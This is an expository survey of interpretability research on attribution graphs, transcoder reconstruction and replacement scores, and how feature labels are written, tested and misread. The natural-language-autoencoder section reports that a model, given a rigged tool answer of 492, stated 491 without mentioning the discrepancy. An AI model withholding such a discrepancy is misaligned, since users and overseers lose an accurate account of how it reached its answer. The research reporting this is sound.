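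For each token, the Cross-Layer TopK method ranks the features of all layers together by activation multiplied by the length of the feature's combined output vector, then keeps the top 360. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, a rule that kept the same number in every layer would keep 10 per layer. Cross-Layer TopK kept 12 to 14 in most of the difficult middle layers and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

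They compared the methods on the same 100 prompts, which they had filtered to exclude trivial predictions:

| Method | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

These scores are averages, unlike those for the "telephone" graph. Cross-Layer TopK had the best scores, but the gain was modest, and 38% of the influence on the answer still came from error nodes. It also reconstructed the last nine layers worse than the fixed rule did.

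The JumpReLU version had by far the largest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through the graph. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor predictor of which method will produce the more complete graph.

They also found that doubling the number of features in the dictionary reduces the error by about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, so getting rid of error nodes by scaling alone would take a lot of compute.

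### Reconstructing a layer and replacing it

All these methods assume that reproducing more of the MLP output explains more of what the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski challenged this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They distinguish reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder matches each MLP layer's output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole replacement model matches the original model's predictions. They measure replacement by KL divergence and top-token agreement. Despite its name, the replacement score belongs to reconstruction in their scheme, because it measures how much of a graph comes from reconstruction errors.

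As an alternative to transcoders, the researchers used the model's own neurons. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features, kept only the strongest few dozen per layer, and trained a linear map to correct the output. On Gemma 3 4B, this sparsified MLP had a much larger reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence, and the pattern held for other models. They concluded that some of what transcoders capture improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

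This is good evidence that the two goals can diverge, but the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already shown that similar training helps transcoders. On GPT-2, it lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and hardly changed the reconstruction error. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the replacement model's predictions became closer to the original's while its graphs became slightly less complete.

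Similarly, adding a skip connection, a linear shortcut from an MLP layer's input to the transcoder's output, reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally didn't improve the replacement score. A likely reason is that the shortcut also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the shortcut contributes can lower the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features and tokens counts towards the replacement score.

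Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the features two-thirds of the way through the model were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations at that depth. Across the open transcoders in the study, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of activations at this depth.

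The remaining features seem less reliable. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features they shared were neuron features. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second transcoder. The researchers also compared how a transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. The neuron features alone matched the MLP about as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05.

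Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. The strongest activations of neurons and transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret, but neurons' weaker activations were more mixed. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, but they found such a neuron for almost none. Graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma transcoders with a similar number of active features. Most of these results come from per-layer transcoders on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so they may not apply to Anthropic's much larger CLTs.

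### Do higher scores bring more insight?

None of these studies shows that people learn more from graphs with higher scores. Zhuo and colleagues describe their higher scores as better interpretability, but they didn't ask anyone to interpret the graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated measures of interpretability. The scores also can't replace the estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, because that estimate measures something different.

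Low scores seem useful as a warning. If most of the influence comes from error nodes, a researcher will struggle to trace the answer back to the prompt, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say this happens in many cases. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to find such prompts and to track progress in training, but they don't treat them as goals in themselves. A high score is less informative. Experiments on the model are still needed to test whether such a graph shows the model's own steps.

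Researchers could check the link with a prediction test in which people work from graphs of the same prompt made with different transcoders. The graphs would need to have the same number of visible nodes, because a larger graph scores higher but takes longer to understand.

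## How do people come to misread a feature?

A wrong label doesn't change a graph's scores, but it misleads anyone who reads the graph. Wrong labels often arise because the evidence researchers read when writing them fits more than one description.

### How researchers write a label

Researchers label a feature from the passages that activate it, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. The passages that Ameisen and colleagues read come from public datasets of general text and chatbot conversations. Some are those that activate the feature most strongly, and others activate it at lower levels, down towards zero.

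The promoted tokens matter because the passages alone can suggest the opposite of what a feature does. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that is active where the next word is likely to be "Austin" but makes the model less likely to output it. Someone who read only the passages would probably call it a "say Austin" feature. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

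Some labels rest on less evidence than this. Hanna and Ameisen labelled transcoder features by hand from the inputs that activated each one most. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote each label from five passages and the tokens the feature most promoted and suppressed. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) described an automatic labelling method for Neuronpedia that also uses promoted tokens, and reported that it was better at recognising "say X" features.

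### Six plus nine

Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check a label completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted how active each feature was at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, while one that depends on the last digits of the two numbers produces a regular pattern of points.

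One feature in the graph for 36+59 is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. When the researchers had only ordinary passages to go on, they looked at the text that came next and thought the feature meant "the sum ends in 5".

These two labels make very different predictions. For any first number, ten of the 100 possible second numbers give a sum that ends in 5, so the wrong label predicts that the feature will be active on 100 × 10 = 1,000 prompts. Ten of the numbers end in 6 and ten end in 9. That gives 10 × 10 = 100 prompts with the 6 first and another 100 with the 9 first, so the right label covers only 200. A few examples show where the labels differ:

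| Prompt | Sum | "Sum ends in 5" predicts | "6 plus 9" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 95 | Active | Active |
| 19+26 | 45 | Active | Active |
| 37+58 | 95 | Active | Inactive |
| 41+54 | 95 | Active | Inactive |
| 36+58 | 94 | Inactive | Inactive |

All 200 sums end in 5, so every prompt that activates the feature fits both labels. The feature is inactive on the 800 sums that contradict the wrong label, so they never appear among its top examples. Reading more top examples would therefore not have corrected the mistake.

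The right label is even harder to find from ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations. A period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6, and the model predicted it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.

Many other examples were citations of journal articles, such as one from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The model seems to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and 1959 appears nowhere in the text. A reader who sees a year ending in 5 has little reason to think of 6 plus 9. The researchers recognized the addition because they already knew the feature from simple sums, and an intervention confirmed that the feature affects the predicted year.

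The wrong label describes the result of the calculation rather than a step in it. Haiku has other features for other pairs of digits, such as 7 and 8, and these also feed into features for "say a number ending in 5". Someone who believed the wrong label would think the model had already worked out the last digit at this point, and would expect to find the same feature in the graph for 37+58.

### Why the model needs this extra step

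No feature that reads the two numbers directly could respond to exactly those sums that end in 5. A feature adds up its inputs before it applies a threshold, so its total input for a + b has the form

input(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

Here p(a) is the contribution of the first number, q(b) that of the second, and c is a constant. Now take a supposed "sum is 5" feature, which should be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Whatever the contributions are,

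input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain p(1), p(2), q(3), q(4) and 2c. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the two inputs on the left are 2 and 3. The inputs on the right must then also add up to 5, so at least one of them is positive. The feature is therefore also active on 1+3 or on 2+4, neither of which makes 5.

Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to the model's own neurons as well as to transcoder features, so the model needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum. The 6-plus-9 feature is part of this step. The researchers call it a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

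Five pairs of digits give a sum that ends in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. If the model had one lookup feature for each pair, each would cover 200 sums, and together they would cover all 1,000 that end in 5. A later feature could then represent "the sum ends in 5" by adding up their outputs.

The constraint may also explain why the graph has another step before the lookup feature. A feature that got its input directly from the numbers and was active on both 6+9 and 9+6 would also have to be active on 6+6 or 9+9. In Haiku's graph, the lookup feature gets its input from a feature for adding something that ends in 9, which gets its input from the number itself.

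### When the dataset suggests the wrong concept

Ameisen and colleagues also couldn't easily tell whether some arithmetic features responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset.

Suppose a feature is equally active on every year that ends in 6, and 2016 accounts for 80% of such years in the dataset. About 16 of 20 randomly chosen examples where the feature is active will then mention 2016, so a reader may label the feature "2016". To catch the mistake, the reader would have to know how common 2016 is in the dataset, or try other years in the same sentence.

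*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed early on how much the dataset matters. BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector, here with 768 numbers. For individual numbers, which they called neurons, the researchers looked at the sentences that produced the highest values.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, while the top sentences from novels described people taking objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each set suggested a clear concept, but the three concepts were unrelated.

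To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators checked each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets checked | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

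Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the examples that activated a neuron most was not evidence that the model used that neuron for a particular concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute misreadings mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a direction differs between datasets.

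The annotators contributed to the problem too. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

The researchers also tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value increased. This was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore do have a meaning that holds across datasets, but top examples from one dataset are a poor way to find them.

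Later methods have reduced this problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored much better than neurons on two automated measures of interpretability. They also take passages from several datasets and include weaker activations, which are often more mixed than the strongest ones. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps researchers check labels, similarly takes five passages from each of four ranges of activation.

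These changes help, but researchers still see only what the chosen datasets contain. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a simple meaning because its examples within each dataset were so similar. Researchers could make the opposite mistake with the addition feature, because its examples look unrelated even though one rule explains them. They have made related mistakes with attention heads, often naming them after the first task they studied.

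### Labels that are too coarse

A label can also be true but leave out too much. Ameisen and colleagues write that their descriptions are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active, and they consider this a major source of error.

When Haiku adds numbers, it uses separate features for saying a number that ends in 5, a number around 50 and a number that starts with 51. Labelling all three "say a number" would be accurate but would miss how they combine to produce an answer. Even when looking at the arithmetic passages, the researchers struggled to distinguish features that represent a number's size at different levels of precision. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that its automatic labels for arithmetic were also too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about.

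The problem is probably worse outside arithmetic. Haiku has many features related to refusing requests, and nobody can list every request and plot when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" combine features that do different jobs at different depths of the model. A graph with these labels might show "harmful request" leading to a refusal but omit several steps in between.

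Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways an automatic label can miss what the examples have in common. The labeller can overlook a pattern in the form of the words. For example, a feature active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" responds to spelling mistakes, but a labeller looking only at meaning might search for a connection between friends and addresses. The labeller can also overlook a pattern in the surrounding text, such as its topic or tone. A feature that is active on unrelated things is a different problem, because a better label would not help.

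Coarse labels are often good enough. On the Dallas prompt, it was useful to know that certain features concerned Texas, even without knowing exactly when each was active. Ameisen and colleagues found that imperfect labels still revealed a lot of structure. How much detail a label needs depends on the claim researchers want to make.

### The same feature on another prompt

One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. Only its connection with Texas matters for naming the state's capital, but its connection with law might matter more on a question about a Texas court. Lindsey and colleagues still consider such a feature interpretable, because its meaning stays the same and only the relevant part changes.

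The part of a feature's meaning that matters for a prompt can be quite far from its most obvious meaning. Ameisen and colleagues asked their 18-layer model to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for different contexts or ways of capitalising the word. For this prompt, they mattered only because "digital" starts with a D.

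A feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Haiku correctly answers 27 for (4 + 5) * 3. Its features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default, so someone who looked at the promoted tokens might label these features "say 9". But in this prompt, 9 is only an intermediate result. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and together with the 4 + 5 features they lead to 27. The label "say 9" would describe what the features do on a simpler prompt but not how they contribute to this answer.

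### Features at the wrong level

Sometimes features don't match the concept that a researcher wants to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who had studied just one of the prompts could easily have called the feature there "say during", even though it was active on only some of them.

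This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains several narrow features where people would expect one general feature. The narrow features may still be meaningful, for instance if each represents a different kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. But a researcher who compares two prompts and finds different features may wrongly conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of how widely a mechanism generalises as lower bounds.

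Larger dictionaries make splitting worse. For example, the features that promoted "during" became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A smaller dictionary would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation. Several researchers have proposed dictionaries that learn broad and narrow features together, which might avoid this tradeoff.

Feature absorption is a related problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. A text about New York should activate both. But if the New York feature's output vector also includes the direction for "US city", the US cities feature can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. Training penalises active features, so it favours using one feature here instead of two.

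*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for a simple case with two features in an SAE, where the narrower concept always implies the broader one. As absorption increases from none to complete, the reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity loss falls, as long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs. Absorption can therefore happen even when training goes well.

A feature could respond to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Its top examples might mention Chicago, Boston and Houston, and because they don't show the exceptions, a researcher would naturally label it "US cities". On a prompt about New York, the feature would be absent from the graph, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had not used the fact that New York is a US city.

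Kim and colleagues use the term "incoherent splitting" for a worse kind of splitting, in which the boundary between two features is arbitrary. For example, each feature might be active on some mathematical terms, with no recognisable difference between the two groups of terms. Each feature looks sensible alone, and someone could label both "mathematics", so a researcher has to compare the two to notice the problem.

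Kim and colleagues studied an SAE for the open model Gemma-2 9B. The SAE has 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. Checking every pair is impractical, so they compare only features whose output vectors have a cosine similarity above a chosen limit, 0.40 by default. In one pair they show, both features are active on tokens starting with "sta".

### Grouping features adds more judgement

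Researchers partly work around splitting by merging features into supernodes, but they then have to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that were active on similar text, sometimes those with similar effects on the output, and sometimes those with similar connections in the graph, depending on what they wanted to explain. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge this.

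The graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how broad a group of features, or supernode, can become. The 18-layer model answers "basketball", and one supernode contains the features that seem to contribute information about Jordan. These include features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, as well as polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

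The "synergy" feature can reasonably be included in the group, because it was active on Jordan's name in this prompt and its other meaning was irrelevant. But someone who sees only the group's name can't know that one of its features usually represents something else. If a researcher used the same group to study another prompt, the word "synergy" could activate part of it without any mention of Jordan.

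A group can also combine features with opposite effects. If one feature adds 4 to an output and another subtracts 3, a single arrow for the group would show only a net effect of 1. Ameisen and colleagues generally try to avoid such groups. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an algorithm for forming supernodes, explicitly requires avoiding them and reports often finding features with similar inputs but opposing effects on the output.

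They therefore measure how similar two features are in their inputs, u, and in their outputs, v, set any negative value to zero, and calculate the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2uv / (u + v)

Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.6 have a combined similarity of 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.15. The developers had to define their own criteria for a good supernode because earlier researchers had grouped features entirely by hand.

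Different criteria can produce very different groups of features from the same graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compared human and automatic groupings for 15 graphs. People placed an average of 34 features per graph in about 7 groups. When the language model could consider every feature in the pruned graph, it placed 208 features in about 8 groups. Its groups scored at least as well as the human ones on automated tests of interpretability, so those tests don't show which features a group should leave out.

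The language model also received the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens when it formed the groups. Human researchers normally know these too, which helps them recognise which part of a feature's meaning is relevant but also makes it easier to find the steps they expect. Someone who knows that the answer is "Austin" will probably look for Texas features and may interpret a vague feature as one of them. Fixing the labels and groups before any intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did, doesn't remove this risk, because researchers still know the prompt and the answer when they choose them.

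## How are feature labels tested, and how often do they fail?

Researchers test a label by using it to predict when the feature will be active. A feature labelled "Texas" should be active on passages about Texas and inactive on other passages. Nobody can check millions of features by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to do it. They call this automated interpretability, and they use the scores to compare labels and the dictionaries that the features come from.

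### Predicting activations from a label

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a label, GPT-4 read it alongside some text and estimated how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

This test, known as simulation, takes a lot of computation because the judge has to produce a number for every token. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe two tests that take less. In detection, the judge reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. If a feature is active only on the word "plaintiff" but has the label "legal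 texts", the label could do well in detection and badly in fuzzing.

Two numbers show whether a label is too broad or too narrow:

precision = passages that fit the label and activate the feature / passages that fit the label

recall = passages that fit the label and activate the feature / passages that activate the feature

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Suppose a feature responds mainly to Texas court cases, but a researcher labels it "Texas". In a set of 100,000 passages, 1,000 mention Texas and 200 activate the feature, including 180 that mention Texas. How good the label looks depends on which passages the researcher checks:

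| Passages checked | Label is right about |
|---|---|
| The 20 that activate the feature most | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| All 200 that activate it | 180 of 200 (recall of 90%) |
| All 1,000 that mention Texas | 180 of 1,000 (precision of 18%) |
| All 100,000 | 99,160 of 100,000 (99.2%) |

The last figure is high only because the feature is rarely active. Someone who always predicted that it was inactive would be right 99.8% of the time.

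OpenAI's score used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. In the Texas example, a random passage shows that the label is too broad only if it mentions Texas without activating the feature. The probability of this is 0.82%, so about 96% of the time none of the five random passages would expose the problem. The mistaken label "the sum ends in 5" from the addition example is also too broad, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

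Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the accuracy of OpenAI's best labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label.

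The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday. Within the sample, labels with higher original scores were no more accurate, but all the scores were already high, which weakens this evidence. Neurons are more often polysemantic than transcoder features, so these error rates don't apply directly to attribution graphs.

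### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring methods on vision and language models by damaging correct labels. They started from data showing which inputs fitted each concept. To imitate a label that was too narrow, they removed half of the matching inputs at random. To imitate one that was too broad, they added an equal number of wrong inputs. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

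Only five of the 18 methods passed, including correlation over evenly sampled inputs and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Recall by itself never fell when the label became too broad. Correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations.

This matters especially for features, because training makes them active on few tokens and the failing methods did worst on rare concepts. It also weakens the evidence that Lorsa units are about as interpretable as SAE features. He and colleagues chose half of their test passages for strong activations, so descriptions that were too broad would mostly have passed.

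### Sorting examples and comparing sentences

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated cross-layer transcoders with two tests that Anthropic had described in August 2024. In one, the sort test, a language model is given the examples that most strongly activate each of two features and has to match a new example to the feature it activates. The model will often choose wrongly if a feature responds to unrelated things or closely resembles the other one.

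The contrastive test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis, and are otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers look for features that are active on only one sentence of a pair. The judge sees other examples of the feature and predicts which sentence activated it. Anthropic developed this test because features often did not match their apparent meaning. A "flower" feature, for example, might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

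The tests differ in what the judge sees and in the mistakes they can reveal:

| Test | Judge sees | Main problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or detection | A label and some text | A label that is too narrow, or too broad if the text includes near misses |
| Fuzzing | A label and marked tokens | A label that fits the passage but not the active token |
| Sort | Examples of two features | Mixed meanings, or features that are hard to tell apart |
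| Contrastive | Examples of one feature and two similar sentences | Examples that suggest too broad a concept |

In the sort and contrastive tests, the judge never sees a written label. The tests measure whether a feature's examples make its behaviour predictable, so a researcher could give the feature the wrong name without changing its score. Anthropic selected versions of the tests partly by checking that scores improved as the SAE's training loss fell, which assumes that a lower loss means better features.

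None of the tests in the table measures how a feature affects the output. A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature but misdescribe its effect. For example, the feature that is active before "Austin" makes the model less likely to output that word. Huang and colleagues tested effects separately and found no evidence that the neurons influenced the model's answers in the way their labels implied.

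### When a feature misses similar text

Ameisen and colleagues found that their scores improved as the transcoders grew. But a feature with clear examples can still stay inactive on similar passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and calculated the share of new passages that activated the feature, which they called the feature's sensitivity.

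One study examined an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages they were tested on, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. These features look reliable when someone reads their examples, but their labels are too broad.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human annotators compared a sample of them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They judged that 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitations.

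The true share of unreliable features may be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. The excluded features were rare or often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passage. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, across seven types of SAE. Larger SAEs can therefore produce features whose examples are easier to interpret but which respond less consistently to similar text.

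### Good scores on random models

Heap and colleagues tested whether automated scores reflect anything a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote labels for 100 features per SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing.

In many cases, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

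The labels for the random models can be correct. A random network still gives each token a fairly consistent representation, so an SAE can find a feature for one particular word. A judge can easily predict when that feature will be active, but the feature is weak evidence of what a model learns in training.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in those of the random models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence about the abstract features in the middle of an attribution graph.

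*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with a fixed random encoder or decoder were only modestly worse than fully trained ones at preserving the model's predictions. A simple classifier given five features to recognise a concept did only 3 to 8% worse with the partly random SAEs.

### How far do people agree?

Having people judge the labels doesn't solve all these problems, because people make mistakes too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online raters to say whether images contained clear concepts, such as a lizard, and the raters were wrong about 13% of the time.

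This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a rater will recognise 87 of them but also report lizards in 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only about 6% of the images marked "lizard" will contain one. The researchers reduced the problem by combining several ratings per image and by choosing the most informative images to check. They also note that earlier studies usually showed people only the strongest examples, and so measured only recall.

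Experts agree fairly well on whether a finished description is plausible. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that explains both what activates an SAE feature and what the feature does to the output. Two experienced researchers independently rated its descriptions of 40 features without seeing the agent's own scores. Their plausibility ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

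They agreed less about the relation between a feature's inputs and its outputs, choosing the same category for 70% of the features (kappa = 0.58). These numbers imply that chance alone would have given about 29% agreement. The relation matters in a circuit because researchers need to know what a feature does as well as when it is active.

Agreement that a description is plausible also doesn't show that it is correct, because two people who read the same misleading examples may accept the same wrong label. A stronger study would ask people to write labels independently and then test their predictions on new text.

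Language models seem able to replace human judges in these tests. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated an automated test on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5 mini on 97.3% of predictions, although the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. A model and a person may still make the same mistake if both rely on an unrepresentative set of examples.

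### People, models and agents as labellers

In a March 2025 footnote, Anthropic's researchers said they preferred human labels to automated ones, based on their experience. They gave no error rates for either. Models have improved a lot since then, and some systems now test their own labels before accepting them.

*SAGE* (2025) divides this work among several language models. One proposes explanations from strongly activating text, and another writes new text to test them. A third examines the feature's activations on the new text, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. This can catch a label that is too broad. For example, the system might test the label "Texas" with sentences about Texan food and find that the feature stays inactive.

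Such a system can still miss meanings it never proposes. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that tests based only on text generated from a label favour labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to both Texas and Oklahoma, every sentence about Texas will activate it and so support the label "Texas". The system therefore also needs a broad sample of ordinary text that activates the feature.

The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) similarly generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about features in Gemma-2 2B. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a model to write labels, starting from labels written by GPT-4o mini. The researchers compare its labels with those of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison can show which model writes better labels, but not whether any of the models writes better labels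 than a careful person would.

A model can also describe a feature without seeing any examples. Anthropic's researchers inserted a feature's output vector in place of X in the phrase "The meaning of the word X is" and let the model continue. In the 18-layer model, this worked for simple features such as "big". For a feature about Michael Jordan, the model wrote that he was "the greatest of all time" but did not name him. Claude 3 Sonnet described a feature for "sheet" in spreadsheets as a thin, flat piece of material. The method succeeded less often on larger models.

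### Describing a whole state in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the step of labelling features one at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model, V, to describe a residual stream vector h in a few paragraphs. Another copy, R, reads only this description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

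error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers encourage readable text by first training both copies on summaries and then penalising large departures from the model's usual language. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 captured about 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question.

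However, NLAs often produce false details. One wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check many claims about the input text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even though the reconstructions improved. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers checked claims by comparing them with the input text, so they couldn't use this method to check claims about the model's reasoning.

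NLAs are useful for suggesting what a model represents at a given token, and they work on much newer models than most attribution graphs do. But they don't show which features caused which others, so they can't replace the labels in a circuit. The researchers found broad agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features, although the descriptions often included details that the researchers couldn't confirm from the features.

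### The missing error rate for published circuits

No published study appears to have measured how often the labels people give to features in circuits are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues report automated scores for their features, but no error rate for the labels in their graphs.

The closest evidence comes from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026), which reanalysed 722 human-labelled features from an earlier project on circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". The labellers' notes show that some of these features responded mainly to scientific text or algebra, while others predicted particular words such as "are".

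When several features share a label, it can be true of all of them, but a reader who knows only the label can't tell which feature a circuit contains or how it differs from the others. McCann proposes testing labels on pairs of similar features. A judge would compare a passage that activates only the first feature with one that activates only the second. If the label "plural nouns" fits both passages, the judge can only guess. McCann has not yet run this test.

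Labellers added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", so at least 5% of the labels were incomplete by the labellers' own account. The true share may be much higher because notes were optional, but an incomplete label may still be correct for the circuit in question.

None of these percentages is an error rate for Anthropic's graphs, because Huang and colleagues studied machine-written labels for neurons, and Tian and colleagues measured how consistently SAE features respond. The studies do show that a label can be seriously wrong even if its examples are clear or its automated score is high.

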